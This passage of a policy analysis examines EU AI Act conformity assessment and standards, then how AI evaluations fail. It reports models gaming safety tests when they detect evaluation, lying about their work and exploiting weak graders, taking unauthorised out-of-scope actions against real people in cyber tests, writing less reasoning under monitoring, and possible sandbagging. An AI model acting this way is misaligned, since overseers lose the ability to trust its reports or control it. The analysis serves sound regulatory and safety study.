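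If the Commission has listed a standard with a restriction, the provider also needs a notified body, but "only on the part of the standard that was restricted". For example, if the Commission restricted one clause on robustness, a face-recognition company could still check its own data, logs and human oversight, while the notified body examined robustness.

This is more precise than the new toy rule, under which the notified body examines the type of toy as a whole. The precision keeps the cost in proportion to the gap, so the Commission has less reason to hesitate before restricting a standard.

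Dividing the check will be harder than the wording suggests. Under the usual procedure, a notified body assesses the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. The Act does not explain how to assess only part of either. A weakness in robustness may also come from the training data, which would fall outside the notified body's part of the check.

The notified body would at least have strong powers under Annex VII. It can get access to the training and testing data, ask for further tests, and run its own if the provider's are not good enough. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model itself. These powers are especially useful if the restricted clause contains a faulty test.

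The rule on restrictions applies to a restriction published in the Official Journal, not to a limit that the standards body declares in Annex Z. If CEN published an AI standard with a list of deviations in that annex, as it did for ISO 14971 in 2012, the rule would not apply. Another rule might, because a notified body is also required where listed standards "do not exist". A sensible authority would read that phrase as referring to each requirement separately, but the text does not make this clear. Whether a notified body examines a gap could therefore depend on whether the gap is recorded in the Official Journal or in Annex Z.

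Sometimes the outsider would be a public authority. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. The Commission is responsible for the check on some systems that a company, or its corporate group, builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the Commission could list a standard, restrict it and then examine the restricted part.

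### Hiring programs, credit scores and the other uses

For the remaining uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body, whether or not a standard exists. It verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation.

A restriction would therefore only shift the burden of proof for the restricted part back to the provider, without changing who checks a hiring program.

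| System | Check before sale | Effect of restricting an AI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | By the provider if it has applied the listed standards, otherwise by a notified body | A notified body checks the restricted part |
| Other uses in Annex III | By the provider | The checker stays the same, but the provider loses the presumption on the restricted part |
| Products such as toys and medical devices | As the product law requires | The manufacturer may lose the option of self-assessment |

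The Act's recitals justify self-assessment on the grounds that certification bodies have limited experience with this kind of risk. That was a reasonable concern in 2024, since a notified body that does not understand hiring programs would add cost without much protection. But self-assessment leaves the outside check weakest for systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. If the provider misses the gap, nobody else is likely to look for it until the program is in use.

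Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified body's check, or parts of it, to the other uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission could use this power to require an outside check only where a standard has a restriction, which would make the hiring program subject to the same rule as the face-recognition system.

For now, restricting a standard for these uses costs companies less than restricting a toy standard, because they do not have to find and pay a notified body. The Commission should therefore be quicker to restrict AI standards than toy standards, and should expect each restriction to achieve less.

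### AI inside regulated products

A high-risk AI component in a toy or medical device goes through the product's own conformity check. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2.

Suppose a high-risk AI component limits the speed of a ride-on toy. The maker applies every relevant toy standard, but the AI standard on robustness is listed with a restriction. The listed standards then don't cover all the requirements in Section 2, so the maker can't opt out of third-party assessment and needs a notified body.

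The July amendment makes this less clear. It adds that a manufacturer need not choose an outside check "only because" the product contains a high-risk AI system, and some companies will quote that sentence as a general exemption. The better reading is that the outside check is required because coverage is missing, not because the product contains AI. That reading makes the two rules consistent, whereas a general exemption would leave the requirement to cover all of Section 2 with no effect.

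Notified bodies that already work under product laws may assess these AI systems if their existing designation shows that they are competent and independent. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The arrangement avoids a shortage of assessors, but a body experienced in assessing toys may have little expertise in machine learning.

### The standards that do not yet exist

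EN 18286 was the first standard listed under the Act, so in mid-October 2026 most of the requirements had none.

| Subject | Article | Can Article 40 give a presumption? | Listed standard, mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Yes | None |
| Data | 10 | Yes | None |
| Technical documentation | 11 | Yes | EN 18286, reportedly for one sentence |
| Logs | 12 | Yes | None |
| Information for users | 13 | Yes | None |
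| Human oversight | 14 | Yes | None |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 15 | Yes | None |
| Quality management | 17 | Not on a literal reading | EN 18286, reportedly for paragraph 1 |

Companies can also show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. Products covered by that law count as meeting the requirements if they satisfy its conditions. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but a gap in a standard for the Cyber Resilience Act could carry over to the AI Act, much as faults in the old door standard spread to other standards that referred to it.

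JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that has existed since June 2021, is drafting the missing standards on risk management, data, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission first formally requested them in 2023. If they took the usual six years from that request, they would arrive in 2029. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted two decisions in support of the committee in autumn 2025.

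The European Union has already postponed the high-risk rules, citing late standards, late common specifications and the slow appointment of national authorities. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research service, expected the rules to apply after two or three years. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards aren't ready. If there is still no standard on data in December 2027, the hiring company will have to show directly that its data meet the Act, and the face-recognition company will need a notified body. That would be inconvenient, but it is better than postponing the requirements again. It is also better than listing a weak standard to meet the deadline, because the machinery record shows how long a gap in a listed standard can last.

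Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Software changes often, so the exemption may be short for many products, but it gives providers a reason to launch early and then describe their updates as minor.

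### Who will look for gaps before listing

The Commission has chosen to assess AI standards itself instead of using the outside consultants it has relied on elsewhere. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from its digital department and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. Seven officials follow the committee's work as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every six months.

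This should catch some gaps earlier than the checks on excavators did. As in the FDA's similar system, though, officials who have commented on a draft for years may find it hard to reject the result. The European Commission stressed that its observers do not draft the text and that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions.

People outside the committee have much less information. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

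When the group asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. This is surprising, because Commission officials attend the meetings. In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Teresa Anjinho welcomed the Commission's cooperation but asked what legal means it had to demand more openness. She noted that the Court of Justice had recognised a public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on documents from the drafting process.

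The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicly requested more transparency from the bodies that write the standards.

Minutes would be especially useful for revealing known gaps. If the experts discuss a hazard but leave it out because they cannot agree on a test, the finished standard may not show that they discussed it. A government that could read the minutes could learn about the gap before it led to an injury. Experts might speak less freely if their employers' competitors could read every remark, but publishing a list of unresolved hazards instead would avoid most of that problem.

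### What signing the Code of Practice gives a provider

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models yet, and the Commission's 2025 request concerned only high-risk systems. For now, providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that turns the obligations in Chapter V into more detailed commitments. All providers must, for example, document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

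A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Otherwise, it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which may reduce the fine.

Following the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity. Legislators stated in a recital to the July amendment that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant one. (The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it evidently means Article 55(2), on models with systemic risk.) The provider still has to demonstrate compliance. The Commission, which alone supervises these models, can decide that following the Code was not enough without first having to rebut a presumption.

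| | Listed standard | Common specification | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, and the Commission lists it | The Commission | Providers sign it, and the Commission assesses whether it is adequate |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, for what it covers | Yes, for what it covers | No |
| Company that does not follow it | Must meet the requirements another way | Must justify an equivalent solution | Must show other adequate means |
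| Response to a gap | Objection, restriction or withdrawal | Amendment by the Commission | Review by the Commission and the AI Board |

The AI Board, which brings together the member states, advises the Commission on whether the Code covers the obligations. The Commission must publish its assessment. Until July, the Commission could also approve a code through a legal act, but legislators removed that power as unnecessary for a document with so little legal force.

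Some commitments need interpretation before anyone can tell whether a provider has met them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The publication finds that the rule on assigning responsibilities most needs clarification, and offers a checklist for it.

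Like EN 18286, this commitment is about how a company organises itself. A provider could appoint excellent people to all four roles and still miss a dangerous capability in its model. The Code does not oblige the Commission to presume conformity, so a gap in it does less legal damage than a gap in a listed standard. It could do as much practical damage if the Commission mostly checked whether companies keep their commitments and seldom asked whether the commitments were enough.

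The legal position would change if the Commission listed a standard for general-purpose models, which Article 40 already allows. Providers may rely on the Code only until such a standard exists. If CEN and CENELEC copied the Code's evaluation methods into the standard, those methods would gain a presumption of conformity. The Commission would then have to look for gaps in the methods before listing the standard, because afterwards it would bear the burden of proving that a model that passed was unsafe.

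## What tests of AI systems are known to miss

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. When this happens, measuring its behaviour in the test more accurately gives no better idea of how it behaves outside the test. Kitchen appliances do not have this problem, because their moving parts do not slow down when a test probe comes near. The probe can be a poor copy of a human hand, as Germany showed for the household appliance standard, a flaw that a better probe can correct.

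Tests can also miss a capability because nobody thought to look for it, or because no earlier model had it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists both problems among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026). It warns that models' awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Test awareness would invalidate a test in a standard, while an unforeseen capability would usually mean the standard lacks a rule.

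### Why a model may behave better under test

Evaluators test for deceptive behaviour, such as cheating on a task and lying about it, by putting a model in a staged situation, called a honeypot, that tempts it to misbehave. For example, they might set a programming task that the model can finish only by cheating, and record a pass if it admits that it could not do the task. The result is useful only if the model would be just as honest with a paying customer.

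A model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere if it has test awareness, meaning that it recognises that it is, or may be, under evaluation. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour in situations they can grade. If those situations share recognisable features, such as an implausibly easy chance to cheat, a model may learn to behave well only when those features are present. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to deceive anyone. A model with goals that its developers would reject has a further reason to behave well in tests, because failing could lead them to retrain it or hold back its release.

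OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test.

A test result is still valid if the model suspects it is being tested but behaves as it would otherwise. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behavior. They have much better figures for the frequency than for the effect.

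### How often models suspect a test

In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as intended. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this figure, which is the highest. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same figure and also describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

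The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested during one test. It does not show that this suspicion improved the model's behavior. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the model suspected a test just as often while working for real customers, the suspicion could hardly explain a difference in behavior between tests and ordinary use.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something people can read, reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts,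 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% but arguably more serious, because it includes only cases where the awareness seems to have affected a choice. That choice may have been minor, and we can't tell from the figure whether the model would have chosen worse without the awareness.

Chinese models show test awareness too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. That pattern suggests that awareness comes with general capability rather than from a quirk of one company's training.

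### How much difference the suspicion makes

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2's suspicion of tests makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

The most direct measurement is small and informal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, placed in a honeypot, cheated by taking a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agent behaviour, lowered the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

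Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the experiment is probably evidence about the model in AISI's test too. If the version without the extra line resembled ordinary use, an evaluator who announced the benchmark would have seen only about a fifth of the true cheating rate.

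That condition is doubtful because the honeypot was obvious and artificial. An announcement is also a much stronger cue than a suspicion. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this line because it had looked the most telling in an earlier experiment.

In peralice's post, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average across a set of honeypots, which are test environments built to tempt a model into cheating. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. At first peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem, but then found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions and exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not built as a trap. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 seems to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A standard that relied on honeypots would have recorded a large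 improvement in honesty that other tasks did not confirm.

However, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". Sonnet 5 is less capable than the Mythos models, though, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that the effect can change between versions.

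Specialists who study the same episode can disagree about why a result improved. After Mythos 5, an earlier model, misbehaved during a cyber test, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

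### When a model takes real people for part of the test

That episode also shows that test awareness can make a model behave worse. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) called the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

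In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

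They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This is right, because a model can be wrong about what is simulated. It is also fair, since a developer that discounts bad results because the model suspected a test should discount good results for the same reason.

### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how test awareness weakens a test. Suppose that a share p of models is hazardous and that safe models always pass. A share q of the hazardous models recognise the test and pass it. Of the hazardous models that do not recognise it, the test catches a share d. A hazardous model then fails only if it misses the test and the test catches it, which has a probability of d(1 − q). It passes with a probability of 1 − d(1 − q). The chance that a model that has passed is hazardous is therefore:

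p(1 − d(1 − q)) / [p(1 − d(1 − q)) + 1 − p]

Take 1,000 models, of which 10% are hazardous, and a test that catches 90% of the hazardous models that do not recognise it.

| Hazardous models that recognise the test (q) | Hazardous models that pass, out of 100 | Safe models that pass, out of 900 | Chance that a passing model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55 | 900 | 5.8% |
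| 90% | 91 | 900 | 9.2% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being hazardous. If 90% of the hazardous models recognise the test, passing it lowers that chance only to 9.2%. If a standard attached a presumption of conformity to this test, all 991 passing models would receive it, and the test records would not help an authority find the 91 hazardous models among them.

Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. If q is 50%, even a test that catches every hazardous model that does not recognise it leaves a 5.3% chance that a passing model is hazardous. Repeating the test does not help either if the same models recognise it each time.

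All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true values. AISI's 96% is the share of cases in which one model, which nobody has shown to be hazardous, considered that it might be under evaluation. It is not an estimate of q, which is the share of hazardous models that recognise a test and pass it. A model can consider that it is being tested and reject the idea, or accept it and fail anyway.

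The formula also treats recognition as all or nothing, although a model may be unsure whether it is being tested and behave only slightly better. The formula is useful mainly for showing that a test should not be judged by its detection rate alone, because evaluators usually measure that rate on models that did not recognise the test, or without knowing whether the models recognised it.

### Emergent capabilities

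An emergent capability is one that a larger or later model has, that smaller or earlier models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the earlier results. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term in 2022 with examples of tasks on which language models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the tasks.

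To illustrate their objection, suppose a model must get 20 steps right in a row to complete a task. If it succeeds at each step 85% of the time, it completes the task in about 4% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. The underlying skill may have improved steadily through 90% and 95%, but an evaluator who recorded only completed tasks would report a sudden leap.

Whether evaluators can forecast a jump in test results depends on what causes it. If it comes from the scoring, they can predict it by tracking the separate steps, but if the model has gained a new kind of ability, earlier results may show no sign of it. The potential harm is much the same in both cases, because an attacker who completes all 20 steps has broken in, whether the skill developed gradually or suddenly.

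### From no successes to success every time

The best recent example comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that evaluators use to measure how well a model can attack it. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The table shows how three OpenAI models did.

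| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).)

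The result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But if all three models faced the same conditions, those conditions do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded.

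Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* somewhat supports the view that the measure exaggerates the jump. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on single tasks and found much smaller differences. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% in evasion. On a task with many steps, though, gains of this size could turn frequent failure into regular success.

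They probably do not account for everything. A score of 100% also cannot show any ability beyond what the tasks require, so the real difference may be larger than Irregular could measure. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That looks like a change in how the models work, as well as in how often they get a step right.

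For standards, the surprise matters more than the explanation. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Its staff specialise in such tests and had watched these abilities grow. In April 2026 they had reported the first model to complete their simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models had beaten their hardest range. Harmonised standards take so long to write that a cyber test which looked demanding at the start of drafting could be far too easy by the time the Commission listed the standard.

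### When the test runs out of hard questions

A test can also fail to find the upper limit of what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit. It still judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because of extra information from Anthropic. METR could not have reached this reasonable judgement by applying a standard's pass mark.

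In biology, evaluators may not notice a dangerous advance in time. Anthropic had expert teams attempt research tasks with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts that this modest improvement probably did not cross a dangerous line, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because an estimate that rises a little with each model does not show what value would be dangerous.

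Test awareness could also make capability tests less reliable, if a model deliberately did badly to appear harmless. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. These findings predate every model in the tests above.

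### Evidence that does not rest on conduct under test

Of the other sources of evidence available to evaluators, interpretability is the most promising for detecting test awareness, because it can reveal a suspicion that the model never writes down. Anthropic's 43% came from this kind of work. But evaluators have to interpret the readouts, and in this case a judge model did part of this. cheema found the wording of the results too confusing to tell how common test awareness was in the transcripts. Also, a readout that shows a model thinking about a test does not show how the model would have behaved without that thought.

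Incidents show what models do when their actions have real consequences, and they can also change a developer's assessment of risk. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain.

People have to find incidents before they can study them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January and was found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million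 of them, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up.

This is a far larger record than any authority has for excavators or toys, but it depends on the developer's choice of what to search and on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models. The incidents also may not show how the models behave in ordinary use, because the models had been told they were in a simulation.

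Monitoring a model during use covers situations that no test designer thought of. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors the complete records of the model's work inside the company, including the reasoning it writes down. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concluded in May 2026 that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether results from honeypots mean much, which makes evidence from actual use more valuable.

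But monitoring has gaps too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the effectiveness and limits of many techniques "poorly understood". AISI also treats the number of cheating attempts one of its monitors found as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some. A lack of detected problems is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

Models can also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when it told them about a monitor, 凤凰网 reports. Models also need less and less written reasoning. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six. In AISI's simulations, a monitor that saw only the models' actions detected recent models less often than older ones.

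The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the ability to monitor AI systems' written reasoning valuable but fragile, and recommends developing standards to measure it. Regular measurement would at least show when that ability was declining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

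## How a partial presumption for AI standards could be built

The Commission could restrict EN 71-1 for wave rollers because it could separate the fault from the rest of the standard. A wave roller's exposed wheel doesn't affect whether a doll has dangerous small parts. A partial presumption for an AI standard depends on the same kind of separation.

Some gaps in AI standards would be easy to separate from the rest of a standard. Gornet and Maxwell describe fairness measures for face recognition that average the error rates of different groups. Suppose a system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% for four equally large groups. Its average is 3%, the same as for a system with a 3% error rate in every group. If a standard relied on this average, the Commission could exclude that formula and leave the other clauses alone.

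### Can test awareness be separated?

Test awareness is harder to separate because it is a property of the model and can affect tests for many hazards. For example, a model that recognises tests could pass a standard's tests for discrimination, false statements and leaks of personal data, but behave worse in use. If the Commission excluded only discrimination, the presumption would still cover the other two hazards, even though their test results would also be unreliable.

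The best reply is to draw the boundary by type of evidence instead of by hazard. An assessor can check whether a company recorded where its data came from, or whether a former employee's password still works, without running the model, and nothing the model does in a test can make up for a missing record. The Commission could therefore exclude the clauses that an assessor checks by observing the model and keep the rest. It similarly excluded every reference to an outdated test document in the standard for doors and gates.

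We can test how far this reply works with a hypothetical risk management standard for the hiring program, which uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants. The standard has six main clauses.

| Clause | What the provider must do | How an assessor checks it | Effect of test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | List the hazards and record what it did about each | Reads the file | None on the record itself |
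| 5 | Record the sources of its data | Reads the records and samples the data | None |
| 6 | Control access and keep logs | Inspects the software around the model | Small, unless the model can alter the logs |
| 7 | Score pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name | Watches the model | Direct |
| 8 | Decide whether the residual risk is acceptable | Reviews the decision | Indirect, through the results of clause 7 |
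| 9 | Monitor decisions about real applicants | Reviews data from use | Smaller, though a model may notice monitoring |

Invented applications may be tidier than real ones, so the model could learn to recognise them and score them more fairly. That would undermine clause 7 and also clause 8, because the provider uses the test results to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a restriction named only clause 7, the provider could still rely on the same doubtful result under clause 8.

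The reply therefore succeeds, but the remaining presumption is less valuable than it looks. Although four of the six clauses keep all or most of their force, the two that lose it were meant to show before sale that the program treats applicants fairly. The authority would have to presume little more than that the company kept good records and secured its software.

Many high-risk systems do not need the restriction because they cannot recognise tests. A credit-scoring formula with twelve inputs, for example, gives the same score whether a tester or a bank enters the numbers. Among models that can recognise tests, the effect on behaviour seems to range from modest to large. That is a reason to require providers to show that their test results hold in use, but not to treat every behavioural test as worthless.

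Unforeseen capabilities are even harder to separate. Suppose an update lets the model infer from the wording of an application that someone is probably ill. No clause is faulty, since clause 4 required the provider to list hazards and the provider listed all those it knew. The Commission can't exclude a hazard that nobody has identified. It could treat clause 4 as CEN treated ISO 14971. The clause would then support a presumption that the provider searched for hazards systematically, but not that it found them all.

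### Excluding clauses or adding conditions

The Commission has at least six ways to deal with the imagined standard. All adapt existing rules or published ideas, but applying them to test awareness is an inference, not a published proposal.

| Option | Where the idea comes from | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the weak clauses | EU toy and machinery lists | Drawing the line by type of evidence |
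| Require further evidence | US nuclear rules | The comparison tests described below |
| Tie the presumption to a version or date | The AI Act's rule on modifications and the review of toy certificates | Ending the presumption when the model changes |
| Require an outside check of the gap | The AI Act's rule for biometric systems | Extending it to hiring programs |
| Publish the residual risk | Gornet and Maxwell on standardised scores | Disclosing test awareness |
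| Refuse to list the standard | The Commission's existing power | Using it because of test awareness |

If the Commission excluded clause 7 and the affected part of clause 8, the provider would have to argue in its technical file that the program was fair. Because the provider assesses itself, no outsider would read the argument before sale. An authority that later received a complaint could ask for the file and would not have to overcome a presumption based on the old test.

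This option has the same weakness as the excavator restriction. It removes a benchmark without supplying another. A provider in a hurry could still run the clause 7 test and submit the result as its own evidence. The restriction should therefore explain the exclusion, so that an inspector can cite the explanation and ask for better evidence.

Alternatively, the Commission could keep the presumption for clause 7 only if the provider adds evidence. The provider could run the test twice, once as usual and once with an added line saying that the model is being tested, as peralice did. If the model treats applicants more fairly with that line, its ordinary test result may be safe to use, but its behaviour clearly depends on whether it is told about the test. The provider should then have to explain why that dependence does not matter in real hiring.

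The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the provider accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A standard approximation for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, gives the runs needed in each version as:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

About 31 runs of each version would be enough to detect a drop from 34% to 7%, the one peralice found. To detect a change in the share of applicants shortlisted from 18% to 20%, the provider would need about 6,000 runs of each. That is manageable for a program that reads applications automatically, but a standard that required only 50 runs would miss the smaller change.

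However, a model may treat even the version without the extra line as a likely test, and so behave equally well in both. This makes a difference between the versions good evidence of a problem, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that there is no problem. A better test would take real past applications and change only the names, since these should be harder to tell from ordinary work. The provider would need permission to use them, and a changed name could still clash with other details in the application.

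The assessor would check the number of runs and the comparison, and the authority could repeat both. This is more useful than a bare exclusion, provided the Commission specifies what counts as a pass. The Commission should not restore the presumption merely because the provider ran an extra test.

### Models that change after the assessment

A developer can replace the model inside a hiring program overnight, while an excavator's cab stays much the same after the sale. In peralice's experiment, successive versions of Claude Fable reacted very differently to the extra line, so a result for one version is unreliable evidence about the next.

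The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented beforehand do not count. But the rule depends on the provider knowing whether an update affects compliance. If the provider relies on a test that the new model can detect, it may wrongly conclude that nothing important has changed.

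If the presumption were tied to a model version, the provider would name that version in its declaration of conformity. When the version changed, the presumption would lapse for clauses 7 and 8 until the provider repeated the tests, but it would continue for the clauses on data records and access. Assessors would check that the tests matched the declared version, and authorities could compare the declaration with the program's logs.

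Version numbers don't reliably show how much a system has changed, though, because a developer can alter a model's instructions or filters without changing the number, or give a new number to a trivial correction. The declaration should therefore also cover the instructions and other software that shape the model's answers. If updates arrived every two months and each new assessment took three months, the provider would hardly ever have a presumption, and might respond by staying on an old version with known security faults. Letting the presumption continue for a short time after an urgent security update would help, as long as the provider then finished the tests.

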